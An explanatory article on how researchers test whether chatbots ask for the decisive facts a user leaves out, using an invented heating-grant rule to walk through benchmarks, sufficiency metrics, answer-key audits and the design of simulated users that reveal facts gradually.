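# Testing whether chatbots ask for the facts they need when users reveal them gradually

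## What it means for a chatbot to draw out missing facts

People who ask a chatbot for advice often leave out facts that would change the answer. Suppose a council offers a grant for a new boiler to people who own their home and receive a means-tested benefit, and someone writes, "My heating broke. Can I get the grant?" One chatbot replies that the grant covers broken heating and explains how to apply. Another asks, "Do you own your home or rent it?" The user rents, so the answer is no. A user who gets the first reply may spend an afternoon on an application that the council will reject.

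The two chatbots differ in whether they ask for the facts needed to apply the grant's rules, though both may know the rules equally well. Researchers have built tests to measure this difference.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing fragment by fragment, and has then been trained further to reply to people. A turn is one message from either side, though some researchers count a question and its reply together as one turn. A transcript is the written record of all the turns. A system prompt is text that the company running the chatbot puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses system prompts to supply the current date and encourage certain habits, according to its *System Prompts*. These prompts apply on Claude's website and in its mobile apps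 but not in its API, the interface through which other programs reach the model. A model tested through the API may therefore ask more or fewer questions than it does on the website or in the apps.

A hidden fact is anything the user knows but leaves out of the opening message. There are always many, and most don't matter. For example, the make of the boiler doesn't affect the grant. A decisive fact is a hidden fact whose value can change the correct decision. The two decisive facts here are ownership and the benefit.

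### Four abilities that fail separately

To get from the opening message to a sound decision, a model has to notice that facts are missing, choose what to ask, judge when it has enough information, and use the answers. The evidence suggests that these are separate skills rather than a single general carefulness.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both noticing that facts are missing and choosing which ones to ask for. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and a range of smaller models logic puzzles whose missing facts a computer can identify exactly. Asked how many facts a puzzle lacked, the models almost never answered "none" (0.6% of the time on average), but when two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Naming the missing facts was even harder. No model picked out the exact set in more than 40%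 of puzzles with two facts missing, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many to look for helped only modestly. The models solved the puzzles once the researchers filled in the missing values, so weak logic does not explain these failures.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) had already found the same split in an easier setting, where a single fact was missing and the model only had to pick the right question from a list. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others of that generation scored above 80% on school arithmetic and below 50% on logic and planning. Huang and colleagues report that newer models solve even a harder version of the arithmetic set, with several facts missing, almost without error. Despite this progress, there is still a gap between solving a problem and knowing what to ask about it.

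Quizzing a chatbot about missing facts also gives it a hint that some are missing. Ordinary conversation provides no such hint. In that setting, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that none of seven models asked for clarification first on more than about a tenth of vague requests.

A model also has to judge when to stop asking. Ownership and the benefit together form a sufficient set for the grant, meaning a set of facts that, once known, settles the decision whatever their values turn out to be. Yet if the user rents, ownership alone settles it, and a question about benefits is wasted. So after each reply the model has to check whether any possibility still open would lead to a different decision, rather than simply count its questions. If it stops too soon, it gives an early answer, one the gathered facts do not yet settle. Over-asking covers both questions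 that come after the facts are sufficient and questions about things that cannot change the decision. Huang and colleagues mostly saw models stop too soon. Giving up hurt the models, but a poor first question did surprisingly little harm. On the logic puzzles, models that asked a wrong question first and a right one second ended up with enough information nearly as often as models that asked a right one first.

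A model can ask good questions and still use the answers poorly. To test how well models use answers, the same researchers gave different models identical transcripts of finished Twenty Questions games and had each name the hidden object. Some models did so far more reliably than others.

### Missing facts and ambiguous requests

The heating message is also ambiguous, because "the grant" could mean the council's scheme or a national one. Li and colleagues separate ambiguity from missing facts by splitting the work into two stages. A model first turns the request into a problem with known quantities, rules and a target to find, and then solves it. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the words fit several different problems, while missing facts make a single, clear problem impossible to solve in the second. In their example of missing facts, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model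 must find how many she has now. In symbols, this is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, which can't be solved without x₀, the number of eggs she started with.

The distinction between an ambiguous request and a missing fact matters for two reasons. First, the competing readings of an ambiguous request are visible in its wording, but, as Huang and colleagues point out, nothing in a request shows that a fact is missing. The model can fill in a likely value without saying so and produce an answer that sounds as confident as a correct one. Second, the distinction affects what a tester can score. People disagree about which reading of a vague phrase is natural, but once the problem is fixed, the facts it requires follow logically.

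Real requests often combine unclear goals with missing facts. Zhang and colleagues contrast "help me work on this text", where the goal is unclear, with "recommend a laptop", where the goal is clear but the budget is missing. The tests that matter most for advice resemble the laptop case, because the person's decision is clear but they have unintentionally left out facts.

A tester also has to know whether the user volunteered each fact, by mentioning it unasked, or the model elicited it with a question. If the user says "I rent, by the way" in the second message, the model learns this without showing that it can ask. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with a simulated user, a program that plays the person seeking help. It reveals a hidden fact only when the model's question matches that fact in meaning, and it deflects irrelevant questions. An open invitation such as "Tell me more about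 your situation" is harder to handle, because it is a kind of question and a talkative person might respond with everything. The tester has to decide how much it should reveal and write that into the disclosure rule, which says when the simulated user reveals a hidden fact.

Philippe Laban and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues compare with their own, split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models over several turns. The models performed worse, even though they never had to ask for anything. This experiment tests how well models use facts that arrive gradually, but not whether they ask for missing ones.

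### Why people leave facts out

Users leave facts out mostly because they do not know which ones matter. Someone who has never read a grant's rules has no reason to mention owning their house. Li and colleagues add that users may not know what information the model lacks. These users assume that the chatbot shares their context. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something one knows. By their count, more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. The problem also appeared when researchers at Oxford had 1,298 members of the public work through medical scenarios.

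Telling people to write better questions will have limited effect, because a user who could list the decisive facts would already understand most of the answer.

### Librarians, doctors and booking systems

Librarians had to draw out missing facts long before chatbots did. Taylor's 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped interviews with specialist librarians to describe the reference interview, the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a visitor actually wants. Taylor wrote that it was a truism at the reference desk that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want". One visitor's request for an address turned into a search on molds. Another visitor wanted to check whether a certain place existed, but needed material on rat repellents.

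Taylor's explanation was that a need passes through four levels before the person asks the librarian. It starts as a vague dissatisfaction, becomes a rambling description in the person's head, then a clear statement, and finally a "compromised" question, trimmed to fit what the person thinks the library can supply. The librarian works back from that question to the need by asking about the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the library's files, and what sort of answer would do. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they need it. A chatbot could also ask about purpose. But much of Taylor's work concerns needs that people have not yet worked out for themselves, which is closer to ambiguity than to the grant.

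Medicine offers a closer comparison. Doctors learn history-taking, a structured interview about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family. If they cut it short and settle on a diagnosis before ruling out the reasonable alternatives, the mistake is called premature closure. For example, a doctor might hear of chest pain after a heavy meal and decide on indigestion without asking whether the pain spreads to the arm. A chatbot that answers too early makes much the same mistake. Huang and colleagues borrow another medical term, the "inference gap", for the difference between what a clinician knows at the point of care and the evidence needed to make a decision about a particular patient.

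Older dialogue systems that booked restaurants or trains worked from a form whose blanks were called slots, such as cuisine, area, price and number of people. The program asked about each empty slot and stopped when the form was full. This works well, but only because a designer has decided in advance which facts matter, and each new subject needs a new form. A language model asked about heating grants has no such form, so it has to work out which facts it needs from the grant's rules, while talking to somebody who has never seen them.

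### Why an exam cannot measure this

Most well-known tests of language models resemble written exams, in which each question comes with all the information needed to answer it. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) calls the use of supplied knowledge passive reasoning and contrasts it with active reasoning, in which the model must obtain information by interacting. An exam exercises only the last of the four abilities, because the model does not have to notice missing facts, ask for them or decide when to stop asking.

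Withholding facts from a chatbot doesn't test whether it will ask for them if the tester marks only the final answer, because the chatbot can guess. Huang and colleagues showed this with MediQ, a collection of medical multiple-choice cases. When they gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking only the opening information and didn't let it ask questions, it chose correctly in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the subset, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full case. By guessing the likeliest answer, a model that never asks a question can therefore score at least two thirds as high as one that has all the facts. Huang and colleagues therefore report both final accuracy, which measures whether the decision was correct regardless of what the model had gathered, and final sufficiency, which measures whether the gathered facts settle the decision regardless of what the model answered, so that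 a lucky guess doesn't count as sufficient.

### The case against asking

Asking is not always good, because questions take the user time and effort, and a chatbot that answers every request with a list of them is a nuisance. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question (OpenAI, 2025). Unless a wrong guess would cause serious problems or the task is too unclear, the model should usually attempt an answer and mention what would improve it. Asked about popular colleges in Rochester, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester. Stopping to ask which Rochester the user meant counts as a fault. But the model should ask questions when a user requests a Valentine's card for their husband,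 since a generic card is of little use, or sends a photograph of a pill bottle that is too blurry to read.

Let p be the chance that the model's assumption is wrong, L what the user loses if it is, and c the burden on the user of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the model should ask when pL > c. Suppose one user in five rents, a doomed application takes three hours, and answering the question takes a minute. Then pL is 36 minutes and c is one minute, so the model should ask. In the Rochester example, a wrong assumption loses the user only a few seconds of reading, so there is little reason to ask. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents working through long tasks with incomplete instructions, measures the improvement in performance per question and varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be.

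Anthropic also leans towards answering first. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for that model dated 9 November, tells Claude to ask no more than one question per reply and to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. As an exception, if someone asks about a medicine dose for a child and gives neither age nor weight, Claude should ask for both.

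As a middle way, a chatbot can state its assumptions in the answer: "Yes, if you own your home and receive a means-tested benefit; otherwise no." For the grant, this is arguably better than either chatbot's reply at the start, since it takes one message and misleads nobody. It works badly when many facts matter, because five yes-or-no facts can combine in 32 ways and the user has to work out which combination applies. That is hard for someone unsure what "means-tested" covers. A conditional answer also does little for a person who needs a decision now, such as whether to go to hospital tonight.

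These policies make test results harder to interpret. The ask rate is the share of conversations in which the model asks a question before it answers. A chatbot that gives a provisional answer and then asks, as both companies recommend for many requests, therefore counts as not having asked. A low ask rate may reflect the companies' intentions as much as the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low ask rates come from training, which rewards direct answers and so discourages models from asking first.

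## Writing test cases with a known set of decisive facts

A low ask rate counts against a chatbot only if the requests had no sound answer without a question. Testers therefore need cases where they know both the right decision and the facts it depends on, and the easiest raw material is a written rule. The boiler grant described so far had two conditions, both compulsory. A slightly richer rule, also invented, brings out more of the difficulties. A council pays a heating grant to tenants by either of two routes:

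- the household's income is low and the landlord consents to the work, or
- anyone living in the home is over 75.

### A decision with a checkable answer

"Can I get the grant?" is a good test question because it has one right answer for any given household, whereas testers would disagree about which replies to "What's the best way to heat my flat?" were good. Even a yes-or-no rule needs precise conditions. "Low income" has to mean a figure, say under £20,000 a year. The landlord's consent has to be something the tenant already has or lacks, because "I think she'd agree" fits neither answer. Someone aged 75 and a half may or may not count as "over 75", so the tester's version should say "76 or older".

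Real rules need the same treatment. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) removed vague wording ("may be eligible"), promises about the future ("can commit to") and dates from the plain-English requirements for 82 benefits in New York City's open data. For each benefit, they then wrote a short program that takes a household's details and determines whether the household qualifies. Their test, BeNYfits, is the published test most similar to the heating grant example. Eligibility for each benefit depends on between 1 and 18 facts, or 4.66 on average.

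The tester also has to decide whether to show the model the rule. No model can have learned about an invented grant in training, so the rule has to go into the system prompt or the opening message. If the model then fails to ask about the landlord, it isn't because it didn't know the rule. BeNYfits also gives models the requirements. The clinical cases in MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues' test suite, normally withhold the guideline, so a poor question there may reflect gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

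The test writer then lists everything the simulated user knows. The list should include the three facts in the rule and several that don't matter, such as the boiler's make, the number of bedrooms and how long the heating has been off. These extra facts make it possible for a model to ask unnecessary questions. Huang and colleagues add decoys for the same reason, including quantities the model could work out from the information it already has.

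The opening message can then be short: "I rent a flat and the boiler has packed up. Can I get the council's heating grant?" This makes clear which grant the user wants and that there is a landlord, but includes nothing about age, income or consent. It is easy to add hints by accident. "My mum is freezing" suggests an older person in the home, and "we can barely pay the bills" suggests a low income. Either would let a model guess a fact it was supposed to ask for.

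### Which facts decide, and how many

The tester finds the decisive facts by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the decision changes. Three yes-or-no facts make eight possible households.

| Household | Someone over 75 | Low income | Landlord consents | Grant due | Questions needed, asking about age, then income, then consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
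| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | 2 |

Households 5 and 6 differ only in the landlord's consent and get different decisions, so consent is decisive. Comparing households 5 and 7 shows that income is decisive too, and comparing households 3 and 7 shows the same for age. Changing the boiler's make never changes a decision. Consent counts as decisive even though it makes no difference to the decision for six of the eight households, because the information available at the start doesn't show which kind of household the model is dealing with.

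Let Ω be the set of situations still possible after the opening message, and let Y(ω) be the right decision in situation ω. A set of facts S is sufficient if any two situations in Ω that agree on every fact in S have the same Y. A sufficient set is minimal if no set with fewer facts is sufficient, and k is the number of facts in a minimal sufficient set. For the grant, k is 3 because no pair of facts is sufficient. Age and income cannot separate household 5 from 6, age and consent cannot separate 5 from 7, and income and consent cannot separate 3 from 7.

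A household may need fewer than k questions. If the model asks about age first and the answer is yes, the grant is due and the conversation can end. If all eight households are equally common, asking in the table's order takes 1.75 questions on average, though any order takes three in the worst case.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with animals. The model knows that a hidden animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts: whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. So k is 3, but if the animal is the shark, the question about gills is enough. They say the penguin needs all three questions, to exclude the other three animals. This is a mistake, because only the penguin has feathers, so that question alone would identify it. The turtle is a better example, because each question rules out only one of the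 other animals (assuming sharks count as egg-layers, as some are).

Huang and colleagues also call k the worst-case number of questions. That is true for the grant, but for a rule that branches, k is only an upper bound. For example, a travel pass might be open to students under 25 and to disabled people aged 25 or over. The minimal sufficient set has three facts, but two questions are enough if the first is about age, because the answer makes one of the other facts irrelevant.

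The tester therefore shouldn't compare the number of questions with k. A model that stops after one question has asked enough for household 1 but answered too early for household 5. The case file needs to record which combinations of answers settle the decision.

### Where the cases come from

Testers can also start from existing questions with known answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete questions from existing tests into pieces. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first of the five pieces is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others give the hourly rate, the target, the melting rate and the fact that the fight is with his sister. Eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, so the answer is five hours,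 but a model that never learns about the melting would answer three.

Laban and Hayashi set five conditions for a valid split:

- The pieces together keep all the information needed for the answer.
- The first piece states the overall aim.
- The remaining pieces make sense in any order.
- Each piece carries a single item, so that there are as many pieces as possible.
- The wording stays close to the original.

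GPT-4o split each question into pieces and reworded them, and the researchers dropped any question that yielded fewer than three pieces. To check that no information was lost, they ran each question ten times in its original form, ten times with the pieces joined into a list, and ten times with the list shuffled after the first piece. They kept a split only if both list versions scored at least 80% as high as the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every split used in the experiments. Inspecting and editing took one to three minutes per question, and each of the six tasks had 90 to 120 questions in the end.

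This method takes little effort, and the answer key comes with the original question. But a piece may not be a decisive fact. The piece about Jay's sister cannot change the answer, yet the five conditions don't exclude it, and the demand for as many pieces as possible even encourages including it. A tester who wants to reuse such splits to study whether chatbots ask for the facts they need has to mark the pieces that matter. The 80% threshold is also lenient, since a split that succeeds in eight runs out of ten passes even if the original succeeded in all ten.

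A computer can identify the decisive facts in logic problems. Each problem in *QuestBench* lacks a single fact. For the logic problems, Li and colleagues used rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", followed by a question about one of Alice's other properties. Their program searched backwards from "yes" and from "no" to collect the combinations of facts that would prove each answer. It then withheld a fact whose value alone would decide the answer. The arithmetic problems required 21 human annotators, who turned word problems into equations. The researchers discarded problems that an annotator could not solve or solved differently from the original answer key.

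MT-InfoSeek extends this from one missing fact to as many as four. Deleting more facts would not work, because some of them might be unnecessary. For the logic problems, the program starts with a valid set, hides one more known fact and checks that the enlarged set would still settle the answer if the newly hidden fact had the opposite value. A second program checks each candidate set of k facts from scratch. It runs through all 2ᵏ combinations of values, discards the impossible ones and confirms that each of the rest settles the answer. It also confirms that every fact in the set affects the answer in at least one combination and that no smaller set would settle the answer.

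Throwing out impossible combinations matters because facts are often linked. Suppose a rule paid a grant if anyone in the home was over 75 or anyone was over 80. Anyone over 80 is also over 75, so also asking about 80 never helps.

Computed sets are the most reliable way to identify which facts were missing, but they come from problems that least resemble what people type to a chatbot, such as working out whether Alice is jittery. In most of MT-InfoSeek, the model also picks its question from a list instead of writing one. The exception is the Twenty Questions game, where models write their own questions, so there is no fixed k. For the clinical cases, Huang and colleagues drew 59 decision trees from textbooks and guidelines and hid the last few findings on the path to each recommendation.

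Zhang and colleagues built VagueBench from real queries to a commercial assistant. They filtered more than 100,000 queries down to 4,930, mostly removing those that were unsafe, the wrong length, greetings, test strings or fragments of longer conversations. Two language models listed the goals and details in each remaining query, 1.36 goals and 4.63 details on average, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers then produced two vaguer versions of each query. One makes the goal vague but keeps the details, which leaves 77% of the listed information on average. The other cuts the query to little more than its topic and leaves 19%. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business meal, at about $120 a head and with a private room, but the chatbot is given only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

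These requests are far more realistic, but their hidden details are whatever one user happened to write down. The annotation does not establish whether a different budget would change the right answer, and a restaurant recommendation has no single right answer. Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of the vague versions warranted a question, but they saw the complete query beside the vague one, which made the missing details easy to notice. The test also removes details from queries by people who had supplied them, and people who leave details out may leave out different ones. *InfoQuest*, a related test, generates its ambiguous requests and their hidden context.

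Medical cases often come from records or from scenarios written by experts. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) converted exam-style patient records by showing the model only the patient's age, gender and main complaint and hiding the rest. The medicine is realistic and each record comes with a correct answer, but the decisive facts among those hidden are not marked. If the model asks a sensible question that the record doesn't cover, the simulated patient has nothing to reveal. Experts can mark the decisive facts, but this takes judgement, so it is worth having two of them do it separately.

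For advice about rules, BeNYfits offers the best compromise because it combines real requirements, programs that apply them, and invented households. Toles and colleagues drew each household's details at random, with constraints to prevent oddities such as five-year-old grandparents. Listing every possible household would be impractical, since 18 yes-or-no facts would give 262,144 combinations. So they generated 10,000 households and kept each one that made the checking programs run lines of code no earlier household had reached. The 56 households they kept covered every line that the 10,000 did.

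### Checking the answer key

Answer keys can be wrong, even when a program produces them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public tests that apply written rules to cases. In one set of tax problems, the reference program did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction came out negative. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so a model that had followed the instructions could have lost marks.

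Some errors are harder to see. In another tax case, Alice should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father, Bob. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but still reached the correct total of $4,000. Similarly, a program that misread the heating grant rule as "income is low, and either the landlord consents or someone is over 75" would give the right decision for six of the eight households. Only households 3 and 4 expose the mistake, so the tester should run every row and compare each result with a decision worked out by hand.

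Xiao and Cai also found conflicting answers in ShARC, a collection in which a model must either answer a question about a rule or ask for clarification. In one pair of development cases, the model would receive exactly the same text, but the answer key required "No" for one and a clarifying question for the other. Only a hidden annotation distinguished them. Such conflicts matter especially for tests of asking, though they were rare in ShARC, and the audit found none among its 8,276 test cases. Searching for identical inputs with different answers is well worth doing, since it takes only a few lines of code.

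### Right answers without questions

A model can do well even on a correct case without asking anything. If each of the three facts about the grant is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others, the chance that the grant is due is

½ + (½ × ½ × ½) = ⅝.

The first term covers homes with someone over 75, and the second covers the low-income route in homes without. A model that always answers "yes" is therefore right in five of eight cases. A model that asks only about age, then answers "yes" if someone is over 75 and "no" otherwise, is right for every household except household 5. Its final accuracy is 87.5%, but its final sufficiency is only 50%, because a "no" about age does not settle the decision.

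Real applicants are rarely so evenly split. In the version of BeNYfits built to cover the programs' code, 47.9% of decisions are positive, compared with only 15.5% in the version that imitates New York's population. A model that turned everyone down in the second version would be right about 84% of the time, so Toles and colleagues report F1 rather than plain accuracy. F1 gives credit for finding the households that qualify.

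Background knowledge makes guessing even easier, which is how the Qwen model could get roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases right without asking anything. In the original 2024 study, Li, Balachandran and colleagues also tried giving models only the question and its answer options. On the larger of their two case sets, GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% with no patient information, 45.6% with the opening information and 55.8% with the full record, so it reached about four fifths of its best score without any hidden facts. Anyone building a set of cases should run these baselines before testing any conversations.

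The main remedy is to keep the opening message fixed and vary the hidden facts behind it. Huang and colleagues call the resulting group of cases a task family. Every case starts with the same words, so no single guess can be right for all of them. For the grant, households 3, 5, 6 and 7 are enough. Two of them should get the grant and two should not, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Each decisive fact also changes the decision between some pair of them. The model that asks only about age still gets three of the four right, so the tester should also record final sufficiency.

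Balancing the cases in this way means the score no longer estimates how often the model would be right for real applicants. BeNYfits addresses this by keeping both versions. The model's first reply also cannot depend on facts it has not seen, so testing eight households with the same opening message reveals little more about whether the model asks at all than testing one. Measuring the ask rate therefore requires many different opening messages.

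The set also needs requests that call for no question, or a model that always asks would look perfect. Zhang and colleagues put 250 complete queries in their test set alongside two vague versions of each. QuestBench includes "No questions needed" among its choices. This is the correct answer for some of its block-stacking puzzles even though part of the starting position is unknown, because the shortest solution is the same whatever the unknown part is.

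An equivalent test message for the grant is: "I rent a flat, the boiler has packed up, and my mother, who is 82, lives with me. Can I get the heating grant?" The message leaves out income and consent, but neither can change the answer. This is a harder check than a message that states all three facts, because a model that tries to collect every fact in the rule will still ask about income.

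## Building a simulated user who gives facts in small pieces

After writing the cases, the tester needs a program that plays the tenant and reveals the hidden facts during the conversation. Mistakes in this program distort the models' scores. If it mentions the landlord's refusal before being asked, a model that never asks questions will seem thorough. A model that asks good questions will seem careless if the program doesn't answer a fair one about income.

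### One turn, step by step

Suppose the tested model responds to the opening message about the heating grant with "How much does your household earn in a year?" The simulator checks whether this is a question or a final decision. It then compares the question with its list of hidden facts and finds that income matches. If the disclosure rule allows that fact to be released now, the simulator replies, "About £17,400." The program saves the question, the matched fact and the reply for scoring.

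Simulators differ in how many of these steps a single language model performs at once. For VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.1 match the question to a hidden fact and phrase the reply in one go. Its instructions list each hidden fact with words that would signal a question about it and a reply to give. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs, to a low 0.1 so that the simulator would behave consistently.

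*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) separates judging a question from replying to it. In this test, models turn plain-English questions into database queries, and a simulated user clears up the ambiguous ones. Three language models vote on whether each clarifying question is relevant to the hidden information, concerns a secondary technical point, or is irrelevant. A tie counts as irrelevant. Irrelevant questions get a fixed refusal, and one of the three models writes the replies to all other questions.

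Separate steps are safer for a grant test. The model that phrases the reply can receive only the facts the rule has released, so it cannot leak the others. The log also makes it possible to tell whether a bad reply came from poor matching or poor phrasing.

The simulator doesn't need the grant's rule or the correct decision either, and withholding them removes another source of leaks. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users private facts but no reference answers or marking criteria. ABISS gives its simulated user fragments of the correct query, so Sullutrone and colleagues added a filter that checks the user's replies for database code and has a model rewrite any that contain it.

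### What prompts the user to reveal a fact

In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, the simulated user revealed at most one piece of information per turn, whether or not the model asked. GPT-4o-mini chose the remaining piece that best fitted the conversation and reworded it. A question could therefore change the order of the pieces, but the user would reveal the rest anyway. A model that answered every message about the heating grant with "Thanks, noted" would receive the tenant's age, income and landlord's position within three turns. Its final sufficiency would be perfect even though it had asked for none of these facts.

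The rule tests whether a model waits for the facts and combines them. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 in conversations where they first tried to answer during the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 where they waited until the last fifth. These averages cover 15 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Waiting may not explain the whole gap, since models may wait more often on some kinds of problem than on others.

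VagueBench releases a fact only in response to a matching question. Its simulated user follows five rules:

1. If a question matches a hidden fact in meaning, the user gives that fact in a short, natural reply. The wording can vary, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" counts as a question about budget.
2. If a question matches nothing, the user gives a vague reply drawn at random from a fixed pool, such as "I haven't decided yet".
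3. The user never volunteers a fact. If a question comes close to several facts but precisely matches one, the user gives only that one.
4. Each fact earns credit once. If the model asks again, the user repeats the answer or says "I mentioned that earlier".
5. If a question matches several facts, the user gives all of them in one reply.

The "Thanks, noted" model would learn nothing from this user, so VagueBench tests whether a model asks and what it chooses to ask about. The fifth rule keeps the simulator from penalising a model that combines two questions, such as "which city and what occasion?" But VagueBench measures efficiency as the number of facts recovered per turn, so a model that asks five questions in each message scores better than one that asks them one at a time. Real users may find five questions at once tiresome. A tester can keep the rule and count questions separately from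 turns.

The second rule suits preferences better than facts. "No particular preference" is a plausible answer when a diner is asked about seating, but it makes no sense when a tenant is asked about income. The reply can also mislead the model. If the simulator fails to recognise an unusually worded question about budget, it will say that the user doesn't mind, even though the user has a limit of $120 a head. "I'd have to check" is a safer reply because it leaves the matter open.

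*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a much shorter instruction. The simulated user answers in one sentence from its background information, and if the background doesn't contain the answer, it replies "That is irrelevant". The instruction is easy to write and check, but the refusal reveals to the model which questions matter. A tenant who has never seen the grant's rules couldn't know that the number of bedrooms is irrelevant. If the simulator misread a question about the landlord and gave the same refusal, the model would have good reason to stop asking about the one subject that could change the decision.

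### Users who hold back, give up or ramble

Some simulated users respond to how the model treats them as well as to what it asks. CompanionBench, a test of AI companions, introduced such a user but described it only briefly. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) then specified and tested the mechanism, which they call a disclosure gate, in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. They wanted to stop systems from scoring well just by asking a lot of questions.

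The user's private information lies at three depths: basic facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five gates, which open in order, control access to it:

1. The first gate is always open.
2. The second opens when the system asks a relevant open question or the topic continues naturally.
3. The third opens when the system accurately reflects a feeling without judging it or burying it in advice.
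4. The fourth opens when the system keeps this up for at least two exchanges in a row.
5. The fifth opens when, in addition, the user has shared a feeling and the system has neither avoided it nor lectured.

The simulated user can share only basic facts at the first two gates. It can share feelings from the third gate onward and vulnerabilities from the fifth, though it may still choose to withhold them.

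After each message from the system, the simulator's state changes according to which of eight kinds of behaviour the message showed. If the system has opened the fourth gate and then lectures, the user retreats to the third and becomes guarded about the current subject. If it sends a bland reply instead, the user retreats to the second but doesn't become guarded. It seems odd that a bland reply sets the user back further than a lecture, and anyone adapting the scheme might want to change this.

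Such a gate is of little use in a heating-grant test, because most tenants expect to state their income when they apply for a benefit. It is more useful where people have a reason to hide something. Someone asking whether a medicine is safe may not admit how much they drink until they are sure the chatbot won't scold them. A low score is then hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to ask about alcohol or may have asked tactlessly. Running the same case with a plain matching rule would help show which happened.

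Liu and colleagues also showed that the gate affects results. When they removed each persona's gate information from the simulator's training data, systems moved up to three places in the ranking of 12. Rerunning the original simulator with a new random seed moved them at most one place. Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 barely changed the ranking but raised every system's score. Scores from different simulators are therefore not comparable, even when the rankings agree, and a tester should report the simulator's model and version as well as the tested model's.

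Two tests of legal advice give the simulated client a personality instead of releasing facts through a series of gates. *DLawBench* (2026) has cooperative, dependent and withdrawn clients. The withdrawn client dodges sensitive questions or says "I don't remember" until the model makes them feel safe. *LegalWorld* (2026) sets the client's willingness to disclose at high, medium or low. A highly willing client describes even unfavourable facts without prompting. A medium client, like a tenant who has nothing to hide but doesn't know the rules, leaves out details that seem unimportant and supplies them when asked. An unwilling client gives vague or short answers until trust improves.

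*LegalWorld* also allows for clients who repeat themselves or express key points unclearly, which tests whether a model can use a messy answer. A rambling tenant might say, "Well, she's hardly ever here, I texted her in March about the damp, then about the boiler, and she said no to that." The model has to find the refusal and connect it to the boiler, not the damp. The tester should make sure the rambling never makes the fact itself ambiguous, because the case would then no longer have a right answer.

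An impatient user stops answering after a while. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built one for image generation, where an assistant asks what a picture should contain. Before the conversation starts, the program draws the number of questions p that the user will answer, up to a limit B. The chance that the user answers no more than b questions is

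Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5.

With a limit of three questions, the user stops answering after one in 19% of conversations, stops after two in 35%, and answers all three in 46%. This tests whether a model asks its most useful question first. For the heating grant, that question is about age, because only that answer can settle the decision by itself.

The underlying facts should stay the same whatever the simulated user's personality. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng and colleagues combine each task with several private descriptions of the user and with a neutral user who has none. In five of the six subject areas, every version also starts from the same opening question and the same first reply by the tested model. If a model then does worse with a guarded user than with the neutral one, the reason cannot be different facts or a worse start.

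### A sample instruction for the heating grant

The following instruction describes a low-income tenant with no one over 75 at home and no consent from the landlord, so the correct decision is that no grant is due.

> You rent a flat and the boiler has broken. You have asked a chatbot whether you can get the council's heating grant. You do not know the grant's rules.
>
> Your facts are:
>
> - Age: you are 58 and live alone.
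> - Income: your household gets £17,400 a year.
> - Consent: you asked your landlord to agree to the work and she refused.
> - Flat: it has two bedrooms.
> - Heating: it has been off for four days.
>
> Answer only what the chatbot's latest message asks, in one or two short sentences. Go by what the question means, however the chatbot words it. If it asks about several facts by name, give all of them. If it invites you to say more without naming a subject, mention only the flat and the heating. If it asks for anything not listed above, say you would have to check. Never make up facts or guess whether you qualify.

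Each row below shows how this user should reply if the question came straight after the opening message.

| Type of question | Model's question | Simulated user's reply | Decisive facts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Has your landlord agreed to the work?" | "No, I asked her and she refused." | Consent |
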